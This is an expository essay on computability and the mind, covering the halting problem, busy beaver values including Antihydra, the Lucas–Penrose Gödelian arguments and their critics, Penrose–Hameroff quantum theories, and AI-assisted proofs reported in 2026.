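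Every decider therefore fails on some program, but no single program makes every decider fail. For any one program and input, either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, though people may not know which. The engineer could also add the old Contrary to a list of special cases. The improved decider would then get that program right but fail on a new Contrary built from the improved version. A decider may still settle nearly all the programs that people care about, since the theorem doesn't determine how many of those it can settle.

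Some deciders never give a wrong answer but sometimes run forever without answering. If the engineer builds Contrary from one of these, either answer about Contrary would be wrong, so the decider never answers and Contrary never gets past its first instruction. An onlooker who knows that the decider is never wrong can work out that Contrary runs forever, although the decider can't give that answer.

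### Turing's mathematical objection

Turing considered what this advantage shows about people in his 1950 paper, under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". He imagined a machine that answers typed yes-or-no questions. Any such machine will answer some questions wrongly, or never answer them, however long the questioner waits. In his example, the questioner describes a machine and asks whether it will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The answering machine must fail if the described machine is related to it roughly as Contrary is to Decider. Turing mentioned Gödel's theorem as the best-known result of this kind, but preferred his own because it is directly about machines. According to the objection, the human intellect has no such limitation, so no machine can equal it.

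Turing replied briefly that people had asserted this freedom from limits "without any sort of proof". But he didn't want to dismiss the objection so quickly, because he recognised the feeling behind it. Someone who asks a machine its critical question knows in advance that any definite answer will be wrong, and feels superior. Turing thought this feeling was genuine but not very important, since people often give wrong answers themselves. The questioner also triumphs over only that one machine. A second machine might answer the first one's critical question correctly, and nobody triumphs over all machines at once. Turing wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might then be other machines cleverer than those people.

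A person can be in much the same position as the machine. Suppose Anna has to say aloud whether a lamp will be on or off in a minute, and the lamp has a microphone and a circuit that sets it to the opposite of what she says. She can't predict it correctly. Her neighbour, who hears her answer and writes down the opposite, is right every time. This doesn't make him cleverer than Anna, since he would also be wrong about a lamp set to the opposite of his own prediction.

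Contrary contains a copy of Decider instead of a microphone. If Anna's thinking were computable, an engineer could in principle put a copy of it into a program and make her fail as Decider does. If her thinking isn't computable, he couldn't do this, but the objection was supposed to establish that it isn't computable, and the theorem by itself is consistent with either possibility.

Turing had given another reply in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, and added that the theorems leave open how intelligent a machine might be if it is not expected to be infallible. His 1950 paper explains how a machine in perfect working order can make mistakes. It distinguishes errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed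 but types something false. A machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion.

A machine that is allowed to err can answer every halting question, as the crude decider does, but it can't get them all right. The theorem doesn't determine how often it will be right about the programs it is actually given. If people also make mistakes, the theorem no longer separates them from machines. The two can still be compared by how often each is right, and on which questions, but nobody can settle that comparison by proof alone.

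### Searches that may never end

A defender of the loop argument has to claim that a person, given enough thought, can always tell whether a program will stop. Some short programs make this claim hard to believe.

One such program tests Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program starts at 4 and looks for two primes that add up to it. After finding 2 + 2, it moves on to 6, which is 3 + 3, then to 8, which is 3 + 5, and so on. It stops if it reaches an even number for which no pair works, so it runs forever exactly when the conjecture is true. Because the number being tested keeps growing, the program never repeats a situation, and a simple loop detector would find no loop.

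*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 states that carries out this search. In September 2025 they still counted the conjecture as open, 283 years after it was posed. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could have settled it by studying those 25 states. Even if a mathematician found a proof tomorrow, generations of people who understood exactly what the search does would have been unable to say whether it ends.

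A program can use extra time just as people can, so the defender can't preserve the human advantage by answering that people need more time. If mathematicians write down the axioms and rules they accept, a program can check every possible proof in order of length. If the rules allow a proof that a given computation never halts, the program will eventually find it. To keep an advantage, people would have to recognise truths that no such set of rules yields, and Lucas and Penrose try to show that people do.

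The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, also corresponds to a program. It concerns a function that governs how the primes are spread among the whole numbers, and it is equivalent to a statement that a computer can check for one whole number after another. Programmers have built a 744-state Turing machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false. For years nobody knew whether it would stop. The proof that freed Miller's test for primes from its assumption also established that this machine never stops.

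Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, rather than as an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library, and had run the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, given ordinary set theory.

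Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. So mathematicians can tell that the 744-state machine runs forever, but they can't yet explain why in a form anyone could follow from beginning to end. Defenders of the loop argument treat the ability to recognise an endless run as a sign of understanding, but here people can recognise one largely without understanding why it is endless. The case doesn't show that machines can manage without people either, since Alpöge guided Claude through months of work to settle a question that people alone had not settled since 1859.

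### The busy beaver

The machines for Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are famous because the problems are famous. A fairer test would ask of every machine of a given size whether it halts. The mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a way to do this in 1962, called the busy beaver game.

*S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could decide whether such a machine halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Therefore, no program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, but once again the theorem doesn't establish which particular values people or programs can find.

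Experts have been poor judges of this. In 1963 Radó called the case of four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published its solution twenty years later, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether any other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

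In 2022 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin started an online project to find out. Hundreds of people joined, most of them without academic posts. In 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof that *S*(5) is 47,176,870, written in Coq, another language for machine-checked proofs. A computer with 13 processor cores can check it in about 45 minutes.

There are about 16.7 trillion five-state rule tables, but many describe the same machine with its states renamed, or differ only in rules that the machine never reaches. Leaving these out reduced the number to 181,385,789. The contributors wrote deciders to sort them. As Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, explain, these are programs that answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown", and each one specialises in a particular kind of endless behaviour. The "unknown" answer is what lets them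 avoid both mistakes and endless runs of their own. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues give the results for the final proof:

| Method | Machines that run forever | Machines that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine for a limited time and looking for loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Tracking which short strings of symbols can occur on the tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Tracking repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 0 |
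| Two methods that use finite automata to describe the tape | 40 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Showing that it behaves like a machine already solved | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The first method settled almost 97% of the machines. It detects exact repetition and repetition that moves along the tape. The machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, for example, will repeat the same moves forever, because each repetition starts at a new rightmost square with only blank tape ahead.

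Most of the other deciders look for a description of the tape and the machine's state that meets three conditions. The blank starting tape fits it, every step from a situation that fits leads to another that fits, and no situation in which the machine stops fits it. If such a description exists, the machine never stops. Counting the Is in Hofstadter's MU puzzle works the same way.

None of the deciders could settle whether thirteen of the machines halt. One of these, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps. Someone who watched it for a lifetime at a billion steps a second would see no sign of the loop. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

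People had all the ideas in this project, but the halting theorem doesn't support a defender who might say that no program could invent a new decider when the old ones fail. The theorem concerns what a fixed program can do for all cases, and the contributors dealt with one finite list. They took years to work out which machines would stop, and without computers they could not have applied their methods to 181 million machines. They might also run out of ideas on a harder list.

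### Antihydra and the sixth value

The list for six states has about 33 billion machines after similar pruning. By September 2025 the contributors had reduced the number of unsolved machines to about 1,214. In November 2026 BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described the sixth value as unsolved. One reason is a machine called Antihydra, whose strange behaviour mxdys reported in June 2024.

Antihydra follows a simple rule for producing numbers, starting with 8. If the current number n is even, the next is 3n/2. If n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra also keeps a score that begins at zero, adding 2 for every even number and subtracting 1 for every odd one. It stops if and only if the score ever falls below zero, which would require more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

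Nobody expects this to happen. If even and odd numbers turn up like heads and tails, the score rises on average. Let *p* be the chance that it ever ends up one point lower than it is now. Half the time the next number is odd and the score drops at once. The other half it goes up by two, and then has to lose three points one after another:

*p* = ½ + ½*p*³

The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The score is already above a billion, and the chance that it will lose all those points is 0.618 multiplied by itself more than a billion times. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues put this chance at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

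This is not a proof, because the rule determines every number, and some hidden pattern might produce a long run of odd numbers. A bad probabilistic model has already predicted that certain machines would stop, when other people had proved that they never do. Brubaker notes in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have been unable to settle it for decades. In June 2026 BusyBeaverWiki was still advertising a trophy for the first person or group to solve Antihydra.

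People at least have a confident guess about whether Antihydra halts. Another six-state machine has an estimated three-in-five chance of running forever, so people don't even have a strong hunch about it.

Larger machines raise a different difficulty. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mathstodon, 230 states are enough for a machine that stops if and only if the standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, are inconsistent. By a theorem of Gödel's, if ZFC is consistent, nobody can prove from its axioms that this machine runs forever. Most mathematicians are still sure that it does.

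### Arguments that people can decide halting

In 2006 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and several colleagues used the busy beaver function to argue that human minds can do more than Turing machines. People had found the function's first few values. The group reasoned that if people can find one value, they can eventually find the next, so in principle they can find them all, which no Turing machine can do.

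The argument's faulty step is the assumption that people who have found one value can find the next. The fifth value took four decades longer than the fourth, and finding the sixth requires settling whether Antihydra halts. By the 230th at the latest, people would need to go beyond the standard axioms, and nobody has shown that they could keep doing this correctly without limit. Finding several values separately also isn't evidence that people have a power machines lack, because for each value there is a program that prints it. No program can produce all of the values, but people haven't done that either.

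Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, offers several arguments that are more technical. The first is about how a Turing machine could answer the question "Is your memory infinite?" A Turing machine has an endless tape, so the right answer is yes. But a program that just prints "yes" would also print it on a computer with a finite tape, where that answer is false. A program that checks the tape square by square would never finish if the tape were endless. Muraleedharan concludes that a Turing machine can't know that its own memory is infinite, whereas the mathematician who defined the machine knows it.

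The mathematician knows the tape is endless because he has the machine's definition. The program lacks that definition and has to work out what kind of machine it is running on. Without the definition, the mathematician would have to walk along the tape looking for an end, and he would do no better than the program. A program given a description of its machine, including the endless tape, could read off the answer as he does. The comparison shows that the two were given different information, but it doesn't show that they can compute different things.

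The second argument is meant to show that a person can help solve the halting problem itself. Muraleedharan proposes to run a program on a machine with a finite memory. The program may stop, or it may repeat an earlier state, which shows that it will run forever. If it fills the memory instead, he counts it among the programs that run forever and use ever more space. But a program that would have stopped with more memory can fill it too, so the memory has to be large enough. Muraleedharan asks a person to set its size by picking a whole number. If every number from 1 to *N* is equally likely, the chance of picking one above a required size *k* is (*N* − *k*)/*N*. This approaches 1 as *N* grows, and Muraleedharan infers that a person choosing from all the whole numbers will pick a large enough one with probability 1.

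But nobody can choose so that all whole numbers are equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but equal ones would add up to zero if each were zero and to more than 1 otherwise. Any real way of choosing has some limit below which at least 99% of the choices fall. If a program needs more memory than that limit, the chosen number will be too small at least 99% of the time. Such programs can be very short. One known six-state machine leaves so many 1s on its tape before it stops that nobody could write out their number in ordinary digits. Even if picking numbers at random did solve the halting problem, a computer with a random element could do the picking, so people would still have no advantage.

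The third argument concerns a robot with a Turing machine for a brain. Muraleedharan argues that there are uncountably many possible environments, too many for even an endless numbered list, and that each requires its own infinite sequence of actions. But each program is a finite text, so all programs can be listed, and they can generate only as many infinite sequences as the list has places. Some environments must therefore be beyond the robot, while Muraleedharan assumes that a person can handle any environment people can operate in.

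This count includes only the sequences that a program can produce without input. A robot with a camera takes input from its surroundings. Its whole program could be to raise its left arm at each black stone and its right arm at each white one in an endless row. There are uncountably many such rows, and with this one short program the robot would perform the correct sequence for each. No person has ever completed an infinite sequence of actions, so the argument also relies on a human ability that nobody has observed.

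Finally, Muraleedharan proposes that quantum measurements in the brain explain the supposed human advantage. A device that repeatedly measures a quantum system prints random digits. Because any sequence could come out, Muraleedharan says the device can compute any real number, including those that no Turing machine can compute. But the device is no better than a machine that prints coin flips forever, because nobody can choose an uncomputable number beforehand and rely on either machine to print its digits.

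## The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose

Mathematicians are confident that the 230-state machine never stops, even though the standard axioms cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose based their case against mechanism on this kind of confidence. A machine works from fixed rules, and the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no suitable set of fixed rules can prove every mathematical truth. If a person can see a truth that a machine's rules cannot prove, she seems not to be that machine.

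### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems apply to formal systems that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A formal system has axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial.

Gödel first gave every formula a number. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and the symbol "=" has the code 2. The formula "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 2, 1, and its number is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Anyone can recover the formula from the number, because 90 factors into primes in only one way. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. "Number *y* is a proof of formula number *x*" then becomes a statement of arithmetic that a program can check.

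Gödel used this code to build a sentence that refers to itself by its number. The actual numbers are enormous, but Lucas (2003), in *The Implications of Gödel's Theorem*, pretends for simplicity that the number is 1024. Sentence 1024 then reads: "There is no proof in this system of sentence 1024." This is the system's Gödel sentence, or *G*.

If the system proved *G*, it could also prove that a proof of sentence 1024 exists, because checking a proof is ordinary arithmetic. That is the denial of *G*, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove *G*, and since *G* is the statement that the system doesn't prove *G*, *G* is true. This is the part of the first incompleteness theorem that Lucas uses.

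The system itself can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can prove "If this system is consistent, then *G*". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could combine the two and prove *G*, which no consistent system of this kind can do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. Someone may still prove it by other means, as Gerhard Gentzen did for ordinary arithmetic in 1936, using a principle about infinite orderings that ordinary arithmetic doesn't contain.

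### Lucas's challenge to the mechanist

In October 1959 Lucas read a paper on these theorems to the Oxford Philosophical Society, and he published it in 1961. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the arithmetical statements it can produce as true correspond to that system's theorems.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
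3. So it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the machine is not an adequate model of her mind.

Lucas compared the argument to a game in which the mechanist first proposes a particular machine and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. He may even add a routine that produces endless Gödel sentences, but the enlarged machine still follows a finite rule and so has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had pointed out that nobody can beat all machines at once, but Lucas thought he didn't need to. He claimed only that his mind differed from each machine anyone might propose, and even a trivial difference would be enough.

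Lucas argued that adding randomness to a machine does not answer his argument against mechanism. He considered a machine that chooses at random among the steps its rules allow, and applied Gödel's theorem to everything it could prove. He accepted that a machine making random choices without such rules would escape the theorem, but said its behaviour would not be "a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour".

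Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and is directly about machines. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect with the same title as his original paper, explains that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it concerns truth. It shows that the machine misses a truth, which a person can recognise, but he found it less obvious that a mind could do what Turing's theorem shows a computer cannot. The contrast is smaller than he supposed, because an onlooker who knows that a halting decider is never wrong also recognises a truth about Contrary that the decider misses. She relies on an assurance that the decider is never wrong, as the person in Gödel's case relies on an assurance that the machine is consistent.

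Lucas had another reason to want a theorem about self-reference. In an interview, *A Strange Piece of Work*, he recalled listening at school to another boy's essay defending materialism. Lucas objected that if materialism were true, the boy could change Lucas's mind only by manipulating his nervous system, not by convincing him with reasons. As an undergraduate he used the same kind of argument, which resembles Lewis's, against Marxism and Freudianism. He could not make it watertight because it applies a theory to itself, and logicians had good reasons to distrust self-reference, but Gödel had shown how to make self-reference exact.

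In his retrospect, Lucas uses Gödel's theorem to complete his schoolboy objection. He says that only an inconsistent machine can escape the Gödel argument, so the mechanist must hold that all minds are inconsistent machines. Arguments would then be worthless, including any argument for mechanism.

Gödel's theorem, however, concerns which sentences a set of rules can produce. It leaves open whether anyone holds a belief because of her reasons, so it doesn't supply what the older objection lacked. Lucas also needs a step from determinism to formal systems. According to *John Lucas* (Swinburne, 2022), he treated a person's initial beliefs as axioms, and the kinds of inference she draws, whether valid or not, as rules. Swinburne objects that Lucas never explained in detail how to derive such a system from a physical description of a person. Even if he had, the laws that fix her thoughts might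 not be computable, and then no formal system need correspond to her. Including her invalid inferences also makes the system likely to be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty when Lucas first tried the argument on him. Gödel's proof shows that *if* the machine is consistent, then *G* is true, but the machine can prove this conditional too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent, which Gödel's proof doesn't establish.

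A person "standing outside the system", as Lucas often puts it, cannot always tell whether the system's Gödel sentence is true. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, gives the example of New Foundations, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. For decades nobody knew whether New Foundations was consistent, so even logicians who understood Gödel's proof could not say whether the theory's Gödel sentence was true. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw settled the question in *NF is Consistent* (2024), with a long and difficult proof that they checked by computer.

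In answer to Putnam, Lucas argued that any plausible model of a mind must be consistent. By the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence. People contradict themselves, but when they notice, they withdraw one of the two statements rather than accept every sentence. Lucas called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". He also considered an inconsistent machine that rejects the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He thought nobody would call this reasonable, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction.

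This shows that people try to be consistent, but someone who tries may still fail. Gottlob Frege was a careful logician, yet in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system contained a contradiction. Lucas replied that people can argue for the consistency of a system from outside it, as Gentzen did for arithmetic. But Gentzen's proof is only as reliable as the principles it uses, and nobody can argue for the consistency of all her own thinking from outside it.

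Lucas's favourite answer was to make the mechanist supply the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) proposes asking the mechanist whether his machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, *G*. If he says yes, the machine is inconsistent and not worth considering. If he says no, there is a sentence the machine can't prove, so it must be consistent and *G* must be true. If he doesn't know, he should find out.

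Krajewski objects that this asks too much of the mechanist. No program can list all the consistent machines and only those, so a mechanist who could always answer correctly would already have a power that no machine has. The question-and-answer routine is also so simple that a program could conduct it. If the mechanist tells a second machine that the first is consistent, the second machine can conclude that *G* is true as easily as Lucas can. Lucas has an advantage over the first machine because he has been told that it is consistent.

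### Machines that cannot know their own program

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that people might be machines that cannot work out their own program. Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires knowing its program, and a program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand.

Lucas answered that a mechanist has to say which machine he means. If its program filled volumes and looked like gibberish, all the world's mathematicians and computers might help to decipher it, but no amount of help is certain to be enough. Krajewski imagines a civilisation of robots that evolve on the Moon until one of them, Luke, happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Even with a complete printout of Luke's program, people might not be able to tell that it matched Lucas's mind or that it was consistent. Luke could say everything about Lucas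 that Lucas says about him, and would no doubt believe that he was superior to Lucas.

According to Swinburne, the argument shows that nobody can know of any particular program that it generates everything some person can know. He calls this result important, but says it does not show that no such program exists. Lucas needed that stronger conclusion to refute mechanism.

In another reply, from 1962, C. H. Whiteley applied the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts. If Lucas asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself, because he asserts something that he says he cannot consistently assert. So the sentence is true. Other people can consistently assert it, but Lucas can't, even if he sees that it is true.

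No one would infer from Whiteley's sentence that everybody except Lucas has a kind of mind that he lacks. Lucas could fairly reply that the sentence names him and depends on the ambiguous word "assert", whereas *G* is a statement about numbers that would be true whoever asserted it. Still, the sentence shows that a thinker can fail to assert a truth because of how it refers to him, rather than because he lacks intelligence. The machine could fail to prove *G* for a similar reason.

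### A method that answers every machine

Lucas seems to have a method: take the machine's program, construct *G* and assert it. Krajewski proves that no such method can work in general, even if its answers are not Gödel sentences. He considers any method that takes a machine and returns a sentence of arithmetic, and that meets three conditions:

1. A program could carry out the method.
2. It returns a sentence for every consistent machine, and perhaps for others.
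3. If the machine is consistent, the sentence is one that the machine does not produce.

He proves that the sentences such a method returns are inconsistent when taken together. Since a program could carry out the method, some machine *K* produces exactly the sentences that the method returns. If those sentences were consistent, *K* would be a consistent machine, so the method would return a sentence for *K* that *K* does not produce. This is impossible, because *K* produces every sentence that the method returns.

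In Lucas's own case, the errors come from inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which states that the machine cannot prove it, so that Gödel sentence is false. Someone who answers every machine with its Gödel sentence will assert some of these falsehoods, because no program can always tell the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones.

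Lucas would reject the first condition. He denied that he was following a fixed method and said that people get "the hang" of the argument and adapt it. He gave the example of a mechanist who adds endless series of Gödel sentences, then further series. Keeping track of the stages requires names for ever larger infinite ordinals, and no program can name all those needed. Douglas Hofstadter concluded that a person would eventually run out of names too. Lucas replied that people invent new ones "not according to some rule but by the exercise of ingenuity".

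If that is right, Krajewski's theorem doesn't apply to Lucas. But then Lucas can't use Gödel's theorem to prove that people do something no program can do, because he already assumed that they do when he described their ingenuity. People have invented names for only a limited number of infinite ordinals, which they could have done whether or not their ingenuity has a limit.

### Penrose's argument of 1994

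Penrose first defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem and applying it to the whole community of mathematicians. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a new argument, designed to avoid the demand for a separate proof that the machine is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia summarises it from a review by Chalmers. Applied to a single mathematician, it runs:

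1. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all her powers of mathematical reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound. So, if she is *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* with the added assumption that she is *F*.
3. She can therefore see, on this supposition, that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But *F*′ has all her powers of reasoning together with her supposition, so it can prove whatever she can see on that supposition.
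6. Steps 3, 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

She infers from her trust in herself that *F* is sound, so she never has to look at *F*'s program. This makes the argument harder to answer with Benacerraf's point about complicated programs, but it also makes the whole argument depend on step 2.

Chalmers objected to that step. He argued that a thinker's claim to know her own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine, so that assumption need not be to blame. A sentence similar to Whiteley's shows how. Suppose a mathematician is certain that none of her firmest beliefs is false, and considers the sentence "This sentence is not one of my firmest beliefs". If it were one of them, it would be false, and she is certain that none of them is. She concludes that it isn't one of them, which makes it true. But she has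 now proved it by reasoning that she trusts completely, so it is one of her firmest beliefs, which contradicts her conclusion.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he claims soundness only for what they find unassailable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott answered with the example of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose can reply that Kempe's proof was never unassailable, but he then needs a way to identify unassailable beliefs without waiting to see whether anyone refutes them.

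The logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in the book. One is Penrose's claim that a consistent system always remains consistent when one adds the statement that it is consistent. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, gives the counterexample of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "Arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. But the statement that this system is consistent implies that arithmetic, which is part of it, is consistent. Adding that statement therefore contradicts the false axiom.

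Feferman thought Penrose could correct such errors without changing his main case. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that opinion.

A deeper problem concerns the words "know" and "true". In step 2, the mathematician has to apply them to statements that already contain them, and unrestricted use of "true" in this way leads to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Logicians usually avoid the paradox by separating statements into levels. Swinburne reports that William Reinhardt proved in 1985, within a standard theory of this kind, that nobody can prove that human knowledge exceeds every formal system. Reinhardt's theorem does not apply to Penrose's new argument, because the argument mixes the levels. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed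 a theory that allows such mixing without paradox, and showed that Penrose's argument fails in it. A defender could look for another theory in which the argument succeeds, but would have to show that this theory also avoids the paradox.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture on 26 December 1951. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether particular equations have solutions in whole numbers.

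To see why one of these must hold, suppose that everything people could ever prove about whole numbers is true, and that some machine could produce exactly those truths. The machine's Gödel sentence would also be true, but the machine would not produce it, so no person could ever prove it. Logicians can turn such a sentence into the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solution. Nobody could find a solution, because there is none, and nobody could ever prove that there is none. One can avoid this result only by denying that a machine could produce exactly what people can prove.

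Lucas counted Gödel as an ally because Gödel did not believe in absolutely unsolvable problems. But Gödel distinguished what he believed from what he had proved. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that, for all anyone had proved, a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist. People might even discover it through experience, but they could not prove that it was equivalent to mathematical intuition, or that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct.

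Unsolved problems do not show which side of the disjunction is right. Antihydra may remain unsolved for another century before someone solves it with a new idea. To show that it is absolutely unsolvable, someone would have to know the limits of every idea that people could ever have.

### Between rules and chance

Lucas and Penrose both thought that reason falls somewhere between following rules and acting at random, but they disagreed about where to find it. Lucas relied on the difference between explaining a falling stone by a regularity in nature and explaining a person's action by her reasons. He offered *G* as evidence that a choice can be reasonable without a rule requiring it. The axioms of arithmetic leave *G* undecided, so a mathematician could add either *G* or its denial without contradiction. But adding *G* isn't a random choice, because *G* is true of the ordinary counting numbers.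 Lucas compared the mathematician to an artist whose new work breaks with his earlier style yet turns out to be right.

This shows that a choice can be reasonable even when a given set of rules doesn't dictate it, but other rules might still dictate it. For example, a program instructed to assume that its axioms are consistent, and to add whatever follows, would add *G* every time.

Penrose, a materialist, looked for the answer in physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states until a measurement leaves it in just one, a change called "collapse". Present theory gives only the probabilities of the outcomes. Penrose thinks that collapse is a physical event connected with gravity, and that a future theory will describe it with a non-computable law. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside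 nerve cells, underlie consciousness and therefore mathematical understanding.

Such a process would be neither computable nor merely random, but it might not escape the dilemma argument. If the new law fixed each outcome, the process would be deterministic, even though no Turing machine could compute it. Lewis's question would then arise again. The wet roofs would still have to make a difference to Anna's conclusion, and an uncomputable law is no better than a computable one at explaining how they could.

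Physicists have questioned whether the brain could use quantum effects in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objection that brains are too warm and their proteins too floppy. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated that a quantum combination in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far less than the time a nerve cell takes to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still short.

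Experiments have produced mixed results. Donadi and colleagues (2020), in *Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse*, looked for the faint radiation that collapses should cause on the simplest version of the gravity theory. They ruled that version out when they did not find the radiation, but Penrose had never committed himself to the detailed mechanism that predicts it. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in how anaesthetics work, but their role could be ordinary chemistry, and the experiment did not test whether anything in them was uncomputable.

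For Penrose's explanation to succeed, physicists would have to discover an uncomputable law of collapse, and no experiment so far points to one. Biologists would have to show that the collapses affect which nerve cells fire. Penrose would also have to explain why this uncomputable process leads mathematicians to truths, since such a process could instead produce uncomputable errors.

### The AI proofs of 2026

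In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the approximations that standard methods give. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The Unique Games proof is better evidence of invention, because mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and the agents' achievement was to make every step exact.

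The proofs of 2026 count heavily against the view that machines can only repeat mathematical ideas that people have had. Lucas sometimes came close to this view, as when he took Gödel's theorem to support human creativity. But his main argument allows for these proofs, since even a blind search through all possible proofs would have found them eventually. In 1961 he expected that machines would one day outdo human minds in many ways, but he held that each would still have a Gödel sentence.

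No record of human achievements could confirm Lucas's claim either. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a person produces in a lifetime is finite, so a program could print it all. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person *could* still do. That is a claim about an ideal limit that neither people nor machines ever reach.

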